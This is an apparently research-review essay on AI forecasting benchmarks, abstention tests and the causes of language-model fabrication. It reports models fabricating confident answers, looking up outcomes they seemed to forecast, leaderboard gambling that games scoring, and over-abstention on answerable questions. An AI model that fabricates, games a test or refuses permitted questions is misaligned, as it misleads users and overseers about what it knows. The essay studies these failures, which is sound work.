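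Search is a bigger source of leaked information about the future. Many forecasting systems use search engines, and researchers limit the results to pages dated before a cutoff, but those dates are often wrong. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and excluded everything after September 2024, they got a page dated January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can reveal later events, because today's search engine ranks old pages by what later turned out to matter. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before the pandemic prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology.

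*Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 of a model's attempts to research questions about events that had already happened. Only 7% of attempts using ordinary search were free of information from after the date limit, compared with 88.5% using a strict date filter. With the filter, the model's accuracy fell by between 5% and 25%, depending on the type of question. Some of that drop may have occurred because the filter also removed every page without a readable date, but it suggests that the model had been looking up some of the answers it appeared to forecast.

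Training data may also include events from after the stated knowledge cutoff, as the Biden and Xi example suggests. Developers publish the date to tell users when answers become unreliable, and don't guarantee that the data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues advise leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release. Telling a model to pretend that it is still 2022 does not help much. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) cites research in which models failed to simulate ignorance of events in their training data.

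Even in live contests, a leaderboard can reward a forecaster for treating an undecided event as settled. Suppose ten questions all depend on who wins an election, and each side is equally likely to win. A forecaster who gives the true probability, 0.5, for all ten gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Another assumes that one party has won and answers 1 or 0 throughout. Half the time this forecaster scores a perfect 0 and comes top, and half the time it scores 1, the worst possible. Its average is 0.5, twice as bad as the first forecaster's, but among hundreds of entrants, a few will have gambled and been lucky. Paleka and colleagues found it unclear whether current models do this, though a human contest winner admitted to something like it. They recommend testing a forecaster over several separate periods, since this kind of luck seldom repeats.

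Paleka and colleagues don't claim to show that any particular result is false. Their warnings apply most to papers that claimed superhuman forecasting based on backtests, evidence that *AI forecasting in 2026* also treats as inconclusive. They apply much less to the Metaculus seasons, where the bots answered before anybody knew the outcome.

### Predictions nobody can score

All of these tests need an outcome, but many of the predictions people ask for will never have one that they can check. "AI will transform schools" is too vague to test and has no date, and a prediction about the year 2200 can't be checked until long after the person asking has died. Alexander lists conditional questions among the next challenges for AI forecasters, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chances of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, that forecast can't be tested, just as no one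 can test whether Napoleon would have won if Grouchy had held off the Prussians.

We can still check whether such predictions are consistent with each other. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.7 that people will be living on Mars in 2200 and, in a separate conversation, a probability of 0.5 that nobody will be living there. Exactly one of these must be true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2.

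Betting shows what is wrong with this. If 0.7 is the right probability, $0.70 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if people live on Mars in 2200. The second answer makes $0.50 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if they don't. Someone who trusts both numbers should be willing to buy both tickets.

| | People live on Mars | Nobody lives on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Price of both tickets | $1.20 | $1.20 |
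| First ticket pays | $1 | $0 |
| Second ticket pays | $0 | $1 |
| Result | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

We know today that the buyer will lose 20 cents whatever happens. If the two probabilities had added to less than 1, say 0.4 and 0.4, the same person should be willing to sell both tickets for $0.80 and would have to pay out $1. In general, with a probability *p* for an event and *q* for its opposite, the certain loss is |*p* + *q* − 1|. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

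The bets only illustrate the contradiction, and the check works even if no one settles them. The errors in the answers 0.7 and 0.5 must add up to at least 0.2, whatever the best probability for people on Mars is.

The same kind of check works on other forecasts. People can't live on Mars without landing there first, so a model that gives a probability of 0.4 to a settlement and 0.3 to a landing by the same date has made a mistake. Or suppose a model puts the chance of a crash at 0.3 if the Democrats win and 0.1 if they lose. Its overall probability of a crash must lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so if it gives 0.35, at least one of its three numbers is wrong. This check works even though the election will leave one of the two conditional forecasts untested.

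Developers have built some of these rules into their systems. In *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, Soru and Marshall (2025) kept the probabilities for rival candidates or teams from adding up to more than 100%. They also reduced the randomness in the model's output to a minimum, and repeated answers to the same question then stayed within 1% of one another. Earlier models were poor at following such rules without help. The original ForecastBench paper found them significantly worse on questions that combined two events, and Paleka and colleagues described them as "not very consistent" in 2025. In August 2026, de Neufville wrote that forecasting agents "now understand probabilities add to 100%".

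Consistent predictions can still be wrong, though. A model that gives a probability of 0.99 to people reaching Mars and 0.01 to the opposite passes the first check. So does a model that reverses those numbers, yet the two can't both be close to right. The forecaster who gambles on one election result can be perfectly consistent about everything that follows from it, as can a novelist or a chatbot that keeps adding to an invented diary.

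Inconsistent probabilities are also easy to repair without learning anything more about Mars. Dividing 0.7 and 0.5 by their sum, 1.2, gives about 0.58 and 0.42. These add up to 1, and no bettor can exploit them.

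## Two large tests of whether models decline questions without answers

A chatbot can give a probability that people will be living on Mars in 2200, but it should decline to answer if a user asks what Napoleon was thinking when he shrugged. Researchers have measured how often models decline when they should, though mostly with questions about things such as medicine, mathematics and made-up terms.

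### Questions that sound unanswerable and questions that don't

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, and on others that do. It groups its 20 sets of questions by what makes a question unanswerable.

| Kind of question | The difficulty | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has a documented, agreed answer | What was Napoleon thinking when he shrugged? |
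| False premise | The question takes something false for granted | Why did Wellington surrender at Waterloo? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | Who is the prime minister of Japan? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a point of view | Was Napoleon a greater man than Wellington? |
| Missing context | The case described lacks a necessary detail | How much of a drug should a dog get, at 5 mg per kilogram of an unstated weight? |
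| Unclear intent | The user could mean several things | When was the battle? |

The dog is Kirichenko and colleagues' example, and the others are only illustrations.

A reply counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing, even if it also answered part of the question. Another language model marked the replies and agreed with human markers on 88% of a sample. The 12% disagreement makes it unwise to compare two models that are a few points apart, but it can't account for the very large differences between kinds of question.

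Models scored close to perfect on Known Unknowns, a set that includes questions about future events and unsolved problems. They scored close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had deleted everything about the patient. In general, models did well when the answer was acknowledged to be unknown, and did badly when the question lacked context, had a false premise or was subjective.

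The researchers made some of the mathematics questions unanswerable in the same way as the medical ones, by deleting everything before the final question. For example, a word problem about a shopper might be cut to "How much change does she get?", with no prices given. Some models made up the missing figures and calculated an answer from them.

The wording of the questions is one likely reason for the split. People who write about unsolved problems usually mention that nobody has solved them, so a model is likely to continue with "nobody knows." A medical question that leaves out the patient's details still looks like thousands of exam questions that have answers. The question about Napoleon's shrug belongs by definition to the category of questions with unknown answers, but it is worded like an ordinary history question, so a chatbot might well answer it even if it would decline to say when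 the universe will end.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference in how well versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained, even though larger models usually know more. On questions whose answers had changed since training, models that were more accurate on other questions in the set abstained less.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. The researchers compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training most improves accuracy. Giving one of the two models up to eight times as much room to reason made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

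The working often contained doubts that the final answer left out, so a user who reads only the answer gets a more confident impression than the working justifies. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this happens because reasoning training rewards definite answers.

The researchers also tracked the model Tülu 3 through its post-training. Training on sample answers and people's preferences improved its abstention on most kinds of question, but not on those with missing context. A final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, undid some of the improvement. Instructing models to abstain in such cases also helped, but the researchers doubt that an instruction makes a model better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

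The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied how much it reasoned. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures describe systems that few people still use.

### Newer models

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Beyond "I Don't Know"*) tested 18 models, including several newer ones, and asked for a reason whenever a model abstained. The possible responses were an answer, a statement that the question had no definite answer, or a statement that the answer was beyond the model's abilities. Napoleon's shrug and Setsuko's diary differ in this way, because only the diary could be looked up. When a chatbot gives its reason for abstaining, the user also learns whether it is worth looking further.

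The researchers scored models from 0 to 100 on each reason for declining to answer, based on how many of the relevant questions a model caught and how rarely it gave that reason wrongly. On questions that required knowledge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for recognizing that a question had no definite answer, but only 29.0 for recognizing that it didn't know the answer itself. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 74.2 on the first and a much higher 67.4 on the second.

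Ren and colleagues also tested ordinary and reasoning versions of five Qwen3 models. On mathematics, all five reasoning versions were worse at admitting their limits than the ordinary ones, and the largest model's score dropped from 84.8 to 0. On knowledge questions, three of the five reasoning versions did better. Questions about dead people mostly test knowledge, so the poor results for reasoning models may matter less on these questions than *AbstentionBench* suggests.

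The newest scores come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test covering fields such as law, health and the humanities. Every question has an answer, and models must answer from memory, so abstaining is right only when a model lacks the answer. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

The company's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. A guess therefore raises the score on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. A second measure, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right.

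When the test came out in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0, as Artificial Analysis (2025) reported. In early December 2026, the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with a net score of 67, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy. The model got 79% of the questions right, and its other results follow from these two numbers:

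- Wrong: 79 − 67 = 12%
- Declined or only partly right: 100 − 79 − 12 = 9%
- Hallucination rate: 12 / (12 + 9) ≈ 57%

Claude Fable 5.2 knows far more than the models of a year earlier, but when it doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, set a record in June that Artificial Analysis (2026) also attributed to accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher overall than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* in The Decoder.

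Other current models make the opposite trade-off. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both had hallucination rates of about 4%, so a capable model can decline nearly everything it doesn't know. But a low rate alone proves little. The next lowest, 8%, belonged to a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, and a program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0%.

A high net score is also a poor guide for someone asking about an obscure diary, because it can come entirely from questions the model can answer. The hallucination rate is more relevant to that user because it measures how the model behaves when it doesn't have the answer.

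### Sixty thousand things that do not exist

Checking whether a model has made something up is often hard, because someone has to find out the truth first. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids this problem by asking about things that do not exist, so any information a model gives about them is made up.

Their benchmark has 62,411 invented items, of which 36,901 are technical terms and 25,510 are names of events, places and creative works. To make some terms, a program joined pieces of real words and put the result into a real phrase. For example, it joined parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to make "entermolecule chemistry". Other terms combine whole words that don't belong together, such as "levamisole dermatitis". To make names, the program attached a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a rarer word,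 as in "Battle for Wagner".

The researchers then searched a collection of 3.4 billion documents for each item, in four capitalizations, and discarded any that turned up. This can't prove that a term has never existed. When they checked part of the benchmark with a web search, 4.6% of the items seemed to exist, but removing those did not change the findings. Two fluent English speakers rated the invented terms as no less plausible or specific than rare real ones. They rated the invented names as just as plausible but less specific, and some names are clumsy enough to look suspicious, such as "Hama Battle of Fort".

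Jung and Gonen asked the models several questions about each item. "Does the term 'X' actually exist?" leaves open whether X exists, while "What does 'X' mean?", "When did the term 'X' originate?" and "Where was 'X' discovered?" all presuppose that it does. A language model judged whether each reply abstained, and in a check on 120 replies it agreed with human markers at least as well as the markers agreed with one another. The table shows how often some of the models fabricated an answer about a sample of roughly a thousand terms.

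| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where was it discovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, a model from 2026, wrongly accepted about 6% of the terms when asked whether they existed, but explained the meaning of about 42% when the question was worded differently. The terms were the same, so the model must have questioned the existence of at least a third of them in one reply and explained them in another. It evidently had some basis for doubting these terms, but whether it told the user depended on the wording of the question.

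Newer models are not reliably better at this. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four questions about terms, though it did better on all four about names. Larger models are not reliably better either. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version explained 51% of the invented terms, while its 8-billion-parameter version explained 26%. Specialized training gave mixed results. MedGemma, a medical model, fabricated answers about invented medical terms roughly half as often as the general model it came from, but SaulLM, a legal model, fabricated answers about invented legal terms more often than its general counterpart. Training a model on history books could therefore make it fabricate more often or less often.

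Jung and Gonen ran these models without web search. They noticed that commercial chatbots often search, find nothing and abstain, so searching helps with invented terms. They expect it to help less with rare real terms, because a search may find a few pages that the model misuses.

### How much room a question leaves

The presupposition can't be the only cause, because questions about meaning, date and place all contain it and most models answered them very differently. Jung and Gonen suggest that how much freedom a question leaves in its answer also matters. A date has to be a particular year, and nothing in "levamisole dermatitis" points to one. The term's meaning is much easier to make up. Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is an inflammation of the skin, so a model can describe a skin reaction to the drug. Questions about a term's etymology, its advantages and similar terms also leave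 a lot of freedom, and models invented more in reply to them than to questions about dates or places.

The researchers counted a cautious guess based on the parts of a term as an abstention, so the failures were mostly replies that gave the meaning as if it were established.

The explanation fits Gemini well but not every model. GPT-OSS invented places more often than meanings, although a place is a narrower thing to ask for. Llama 3.1 8B went against the presupposition effect, inventing dates for fewer than 1% of the terms but accepting 14% of them as real when asked directly. This may be partly because answers like "no date is recorded for this" counted as abstentions even though they imply that the thing exists. Unlike the other questions, the existence question avoids the presupposition and can be answered yes or no, and *PhantomBench* can't fully separate the effects of these two differences.

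Its results for reasoning are also hard to compare with those of *AbstentionBench*. The reasoning models generally fabricated more than the ordinary ones, but GPT-OSS did better with medium effort than with low, and its rate of fabrication for invented places fell from 73% to 44%. At medium effort, however, the model often ran out of space before answering, and the researchers left out those replies. If this happened mostly with the terms it handled worst, the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

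### Abstentions that contain false claims

An abstention can still mislead the reader. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found that 23 made specific factual claims about something related. They checked these claims and found that 11 of the 64 replies (17%) contained something false.

One question concerned an invented "Delta Air train crash". Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that there didn't appear to be any well-documented event of that name. It then described a supposed 2017 derailment near Atlanta's airport that briefly grounded a Delta plane. The researchers marked this incident as a fabrication. The model's initial admission probably makes the fabrication easier to believe, because readers tend to trust a speaker who has just admitted ignorance.

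The sample is small and the replies came from several models, so 17% is a rough figure. It still means the share of abstentions overstates the share of trustworthy replies. A chatbot asked about Napoleon's shrug could say that nobody recorded his thoughts, then add that he had slept badly because he was worried about his son. The judge in *PhantomBench* would probably have passed such a reply, since it was judging whether the model had abstained.

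### The cost of declining too often

A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on unanswerable ones but would be useless. Kirichenko and colleagues checked for this over-abstention by measuring both recall and precision. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that are justified.

Suppose a test has 100 questions with answers and 100 without. A model that abstains on 80 of the unanswerable questions and 5 of the answerable ones has a recall of 80% and a precision of 80/85, or about 94%. A model that abstains on all 200 has a recall of 100% but a precision of 50%. The models in *AbstentionBench* generally had high precision, and they answered unanswerable questions far more often than they declined answerable ones.

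Jung and Gonen found more of a trade-off. They asked the same kinds of question about common real things, each appearing at least 500 times in their document collection. Most models declined far more often when the thing was invented. But the three models that abstained most on the invented items, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on the real ones, so some of their apparent good judgement was probably a general reluctance to answer.

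*AA-Omniscience* penalizes needless abstention indirectly. The model loses no points for abstaining, but it misses the point it would have earned by answering.

A model that declines too many questions about the dead would deprive users of things that people wrote down. If a pupil asks whether Anne Frank still believed in people's goodness in July 1944, a chatbot that says nobody can know another person's mind has failed, because her diary contains an answer.

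### From invented terms to feelings

Neither *AbstentionBench* nor *PhantomBench* measures how models handle the inner states of historical people. *AbstentionBench* includes questions with unknown answers and subjective questions, but the subjective ones concern matters such as moral dilemmas. All the items in *PhantomBench* are things, names or events. Any conclusion about feelings drawn from these tests is therefore an inference.

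"What did she feel?" presupposes that there is an answer, and many answers would fit. A schoolgirl reading about a lost battle could feel pride, dread, relief or numbness. "What does 'levamisole dermatitis' mean?" is similar in both respects, and Gemini 3.6 Flash handled it much worse than a question about whether something exists. If the same pattern holds, models should invent feelings more readily than dates, and should do better when a user asks whether any record of the feeling survives. Sand's three chats fit this pattern but are weak support for it.

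However, a model can reject the question about the Battle for Wagner by denying that the battle took place, whereas Setsuko did feel something when she read her newspaper. The false part of a question about an unrecorded feeling is the unspoken assumption that somebody knows the answer, which may be harder for a model to detect. Models may also do better here than the comparison suggests, because they did very well on openly unknowable questions and may treat questions about a dead person's private thoughts the same way.

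Setsuko's diary is also rare rather than invented. Jung and Gonen found that models which often abstained on invented items tended to abstain on rare real ones too (a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation with common items was only 0.31. They conclude that invented items can stand in for rare ones. This can be true even though Fan and colleagues found that models guess more about obscure real works than about made-up ones. The correlation means that the models that are more cautious about invented items are also more cautious about rare ones, even if every model guesses more about the rare ones. *PhantomBench* may therefore be a fair guide to which model to trust with a question about an obscure diary, but still underestimate how often that model will make something up.

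A direct test would need questions that separate the presupposition from the amount of room in the answer. Four versions of the question about Napoleon's shrug would do this:

| | Little room | A lot of room |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about the record | Does any source say that Napoleon was afraid when he shrugged? | Does any source say what Napoleon felt when he shrugged? |
| Takes an answer for granted | Was Napoleon afraid when he shrugged? | What did Napoleon feel when he shrugged? |

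Historians could write such questions about several hundred moments in different people's lives. For some moments, a well-known letter or diary should record the feeling, so that the test can identify models that decline too often. For others, the only record should be on paper that no model has been trained on, so that the historians can compare an invented feeling with the real one, as Sand did. For the rest, specialists should know of no record, and any unqualified statement about the feeling would count as a fabrication, however plausible.

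Jung and Gonen found false claims in replies that declined to answer, so the markers would need to judge each sentence as well as the whole reply. A hedge that cites real evidence should pass. The researchers should also ask each question several times, with and without web search.

Finding unread diaries for such a test would take far longer than recombining words, and each diary would be useful only until its text entered some model's training data. Specialists could also be wrong that no record survives, since they can report only that they know of none. Similarly, Jung and Gonen can report only that a term was missing from 3.4 billion documents.

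## Why models fill the gap instead of saying they do not know

Gemini 3.6 Flash explained many invented terms that it had rejected when asked a plainer question, so ignorance alone can't account for what it made up. Something in the way developers build and score models must also favour answering over admitting ignorance. Researchers have looked for this cause in pretraining, post-training and the network's internal activity.

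### A birthday missing from the training text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation starts with pretraining and assumes that every statement in the training text is true. This assumption is generous, since real training text contains many mistakes and works of fiction, but it lets them show that a model would make things up even if it had learned only from true statements.

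Suppose the training text never mentions a certain woman's birthday. The model has learned from many examples that a date follows "was born on", but it has no evidence for any particular date, so its best prediction gives each one a probability of 1/365, ignoring leap years. The program then picks and prints one date, which is wrong 364 times out of 365. The probabilities reflect what the model has learned, but the reader sees only the date.

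To make the argument general, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Someone presents a statement, and the model has to classify it as valid or as an error. Half of the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

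error rate ≥ 2 × (Is-It-Valid mistake rate) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

*V* is the number of valid statements. *δ* measures miscalibration, which here means the gap between the total probability the model gives to all the statements above the cut-off and the share of the real text they make up. Calibration here refers to the model's internal probabilities, since the model that prints a birthday prints no confidence level with it.

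The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each leads to errors in the model's writing. It can accept false statements. Every statement it accepts has a probability above 1/*E*, so if it accepts a tenth of all possible errors, the model must write errors at least a tenth of the time. The classifier can also reject true statements. If much of the real text falls below the cut-off, a calibrated model must write below-cut-off statements just as often. Few of those can be true, because there are only *V* valid statements and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/*E*. The 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

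For the missing birthday, *V* is 1 and *E* is 364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is right about the false dates but wrong about the true one, so its mistake rate is 1/2. Since *δ* is 0, the error rate must be at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is very close to the 364/365 we got by counting.

### Facts that appear only once

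Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample leaves out can be used for birthdays missing from a training text. If a fifth of the mentions in a large sample are of people mentioned only once, the chance that the next mention is of somebody new is also about a fifth. A calibrated model has to guess the birthdays of new people, and its guesses are nearly always wrong. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a model just after pretraining to fabricate at least 20% of birthdays.

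The model may have memorized all the once-mentioned birthdays. They matter because the number of them shows how many other birthdays the sample missed.

The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts some corrections from the share *s* of facts seen once in *N* training statements:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

With *s* = 0.2 and a hundred million statements, the corrections for birthdays are about 0.005 and 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model would still be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only ten thousand statements, the second correction is about 0.9, which makes the lower bound negative and therefore uninformative. Models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong because these appear repeatedly in any large collection of text.

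Adding honest admissions of ignorance to the training text would not solve the problem, because the theorem already allows for them. If one in ten texts about obscure people says that the birthday is unknown, a calibrated model will give that answer about one time in ten and a date the other nine. It has learned how often writers admit ignorance, but those writers had different information from the model. Training text may contain even fewer admissions of ignorance about feelings, because a biographer who doesn't know what somebody felt usually leaves it out.

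All of this depends on *δ* being small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining reduces *δ*, because a model with a large *δ* could improve its predictions simply by rescaling its probabilities. They also reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that its probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. Post-training can therefore break the link between prediction and fabrication, and it does reduce fabrication.

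### Why guessing pays on a test

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so even guessing someone's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains fabrications.

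Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

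Their remedy is to take points off for errors. Choose a level of confidence *t* below which a model should abstain, and make each wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only if this is positive. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With *t* = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later version.)

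| Probability of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1/365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |

The net score in *AA-Omniscience* uses the same rule with *t* = 0.5, since a wrong answer loses one point. Penalties like these are old, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty. No single threshold suits every question, because a wrong load limit for an elevator does more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym. A model given the rule can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, so one model could do well at every threshold.

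One simple way to reduce fabrication is to have a model answer a question twice and abstain if it judges that its two answers disagree. In a test on four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, this reduced the number of wrong answers for every model but also the number of right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

The argument proves that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but it can't show how much of a particular chatbot's fabrication comes from such grading. Developers can also resist the incentive, since Gemini 4 Carbon declines to answer nearly everything it doesn't know and is still among the leading models. The threshold only helps a model that can estimate *p* reasonably well. If the training text repeats a legend about Napoleon's mood often enough, a model may give the legend a probability of 0.9 and answer.

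### Whether raters prefer a confident answer

Post-training can add to the pressure from benchmarks. Developers often show people two answers to a question and ask which is better. They train a second program, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. If people prefer answers that sound sure, the language model will learn to produce them.

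*The Polite Liar* (2025) claims that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, and that they often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. This is plausible, but the paper offers thin evidence for it. For the second claim, it cites a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues, in which people compared summaries of texts. A preference for fuller summaries is weak evidence of how people would judge an answer such as "nobody recorded what she felt".

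Other results suggest the opposite. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training on people's preferences helped the model Tülu 3 abstain on most kinds of unanswerable question, and Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback reduced fabrication. Both sets of results could be true, because raters might punish a false statement that they recognize and still prefer the more confident of two statements that they can't check.

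That would be a problem for questions about the dead. A rater who reads that a schoolgirl on Saipan lost her faith in the war can't look up her feelings, so the rater has to judge the answer mostly by its tone and detail. This would be easy to test by giving raters the same answer with and without a hedge, for claims they can check and claims they can't.

### A signal that recognized names suppress

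As a network processes text, its internal activity consists of long lists of numbers. Researchers can split this activity into features, patterns that become active for one kind of content, such as sports or unfamiliar names. They can strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the output changes.

Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without any chat formatting, and it continued with "pickleball". Batkin is not a known sportsman, and the model had produced a likely kind of word. When they asked about Batkin in a chat, the model replied that it couldn't find a definitive record of such a person. They published the results in the Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025.

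The researchers traced the second reply to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format activates these features whatever the question is, so declining seems to be this model's default. Features for unfamiliar names increase their activation. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

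They checked this by changing the strength of the features. Strengthening the known-answer features for the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them for the question about Jordan sometimes made it produce words such as "Underspecified".

A third case shows how the mechanism can fail. When asked to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some of the known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too. Most likely, recognizing Karpathy's name was enough to turn off the default, even though the model had no paper to go with the name.

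Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be very strong to have any effect. Anthropic's researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had found something similar in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a thing as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for known things, and others almost only for unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for known things responded to the song title "Yellow Submarine", and a feature for unknown things responded to the made-up title "Turquoise Submarine".

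The researchers then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about things it did not know. Strengthening the unknown feature made the model decline nearly all of them, and removing it from the network made the model decline far fewer. Strengthening the known feature lowered refusals only slightly on average, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a made-up player. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

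Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before any chat training. So pretraining had already produced a signal for unfamiliar names, and post-training seems to have connected it to declining to answer. This fits the statistical argument. Pretraining alone doesn't train a model to act on such a signal, because a date is still the most likely text to follow "was born on", even when the name is unfamiliar.

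### A famous person's unrecorded feeling

Napoleon's name should activate the known-person features as strongly as almost any name. If that suppresses the model's default of declining to answer, a chatbot might say what he felt when he shrugged although no one recorded it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly named a paper as Karpathy's. The features would be responding to Napoleon even though the record lacks that one moment.

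This is only a hypothesis, and it doesn't fit every case. Hardly any text mentions Setsuko S., so her name should have left the default in place, but two of Sand's three chatbots invented a diary for her. Perhaps the mention of Saipan suppressed the default, since Anthropic's researchers think that known topics can do this as well as familiar names. Or perhaps faint traces in the training text were enough to prompt a guess, as Fan and colleagues suggest for obscure works. The wording of the question matters too, since Jung and Gonen got about twice as many fabrications when they asked what an invented item meant as when they asked whether it existed.

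The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment on Polish-language models. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The models were given names and had to say in one sentence who or what each one was. The names were presented as those of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and each group had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones, and 42 invented ones.

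Brzezinka measured how concentrated the network's activity was just before the answer began. This measure separated famous names from invented ones with a score of 0.95 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also separated famous names from obscure real ones, so the signal was not just a reaction to odd spelling. The signal appeared even in the smallest model.

A model could recognize an athlete without knowing about them. Each model described each athlete five times, and a strict judge counted how many of the 42 famous athletes the model described correctly all five times. A more lenient judge did not penalize omissions or answers that broke off early.

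| Model | Famous athletes always right, strict judge | Famous athletes always right, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

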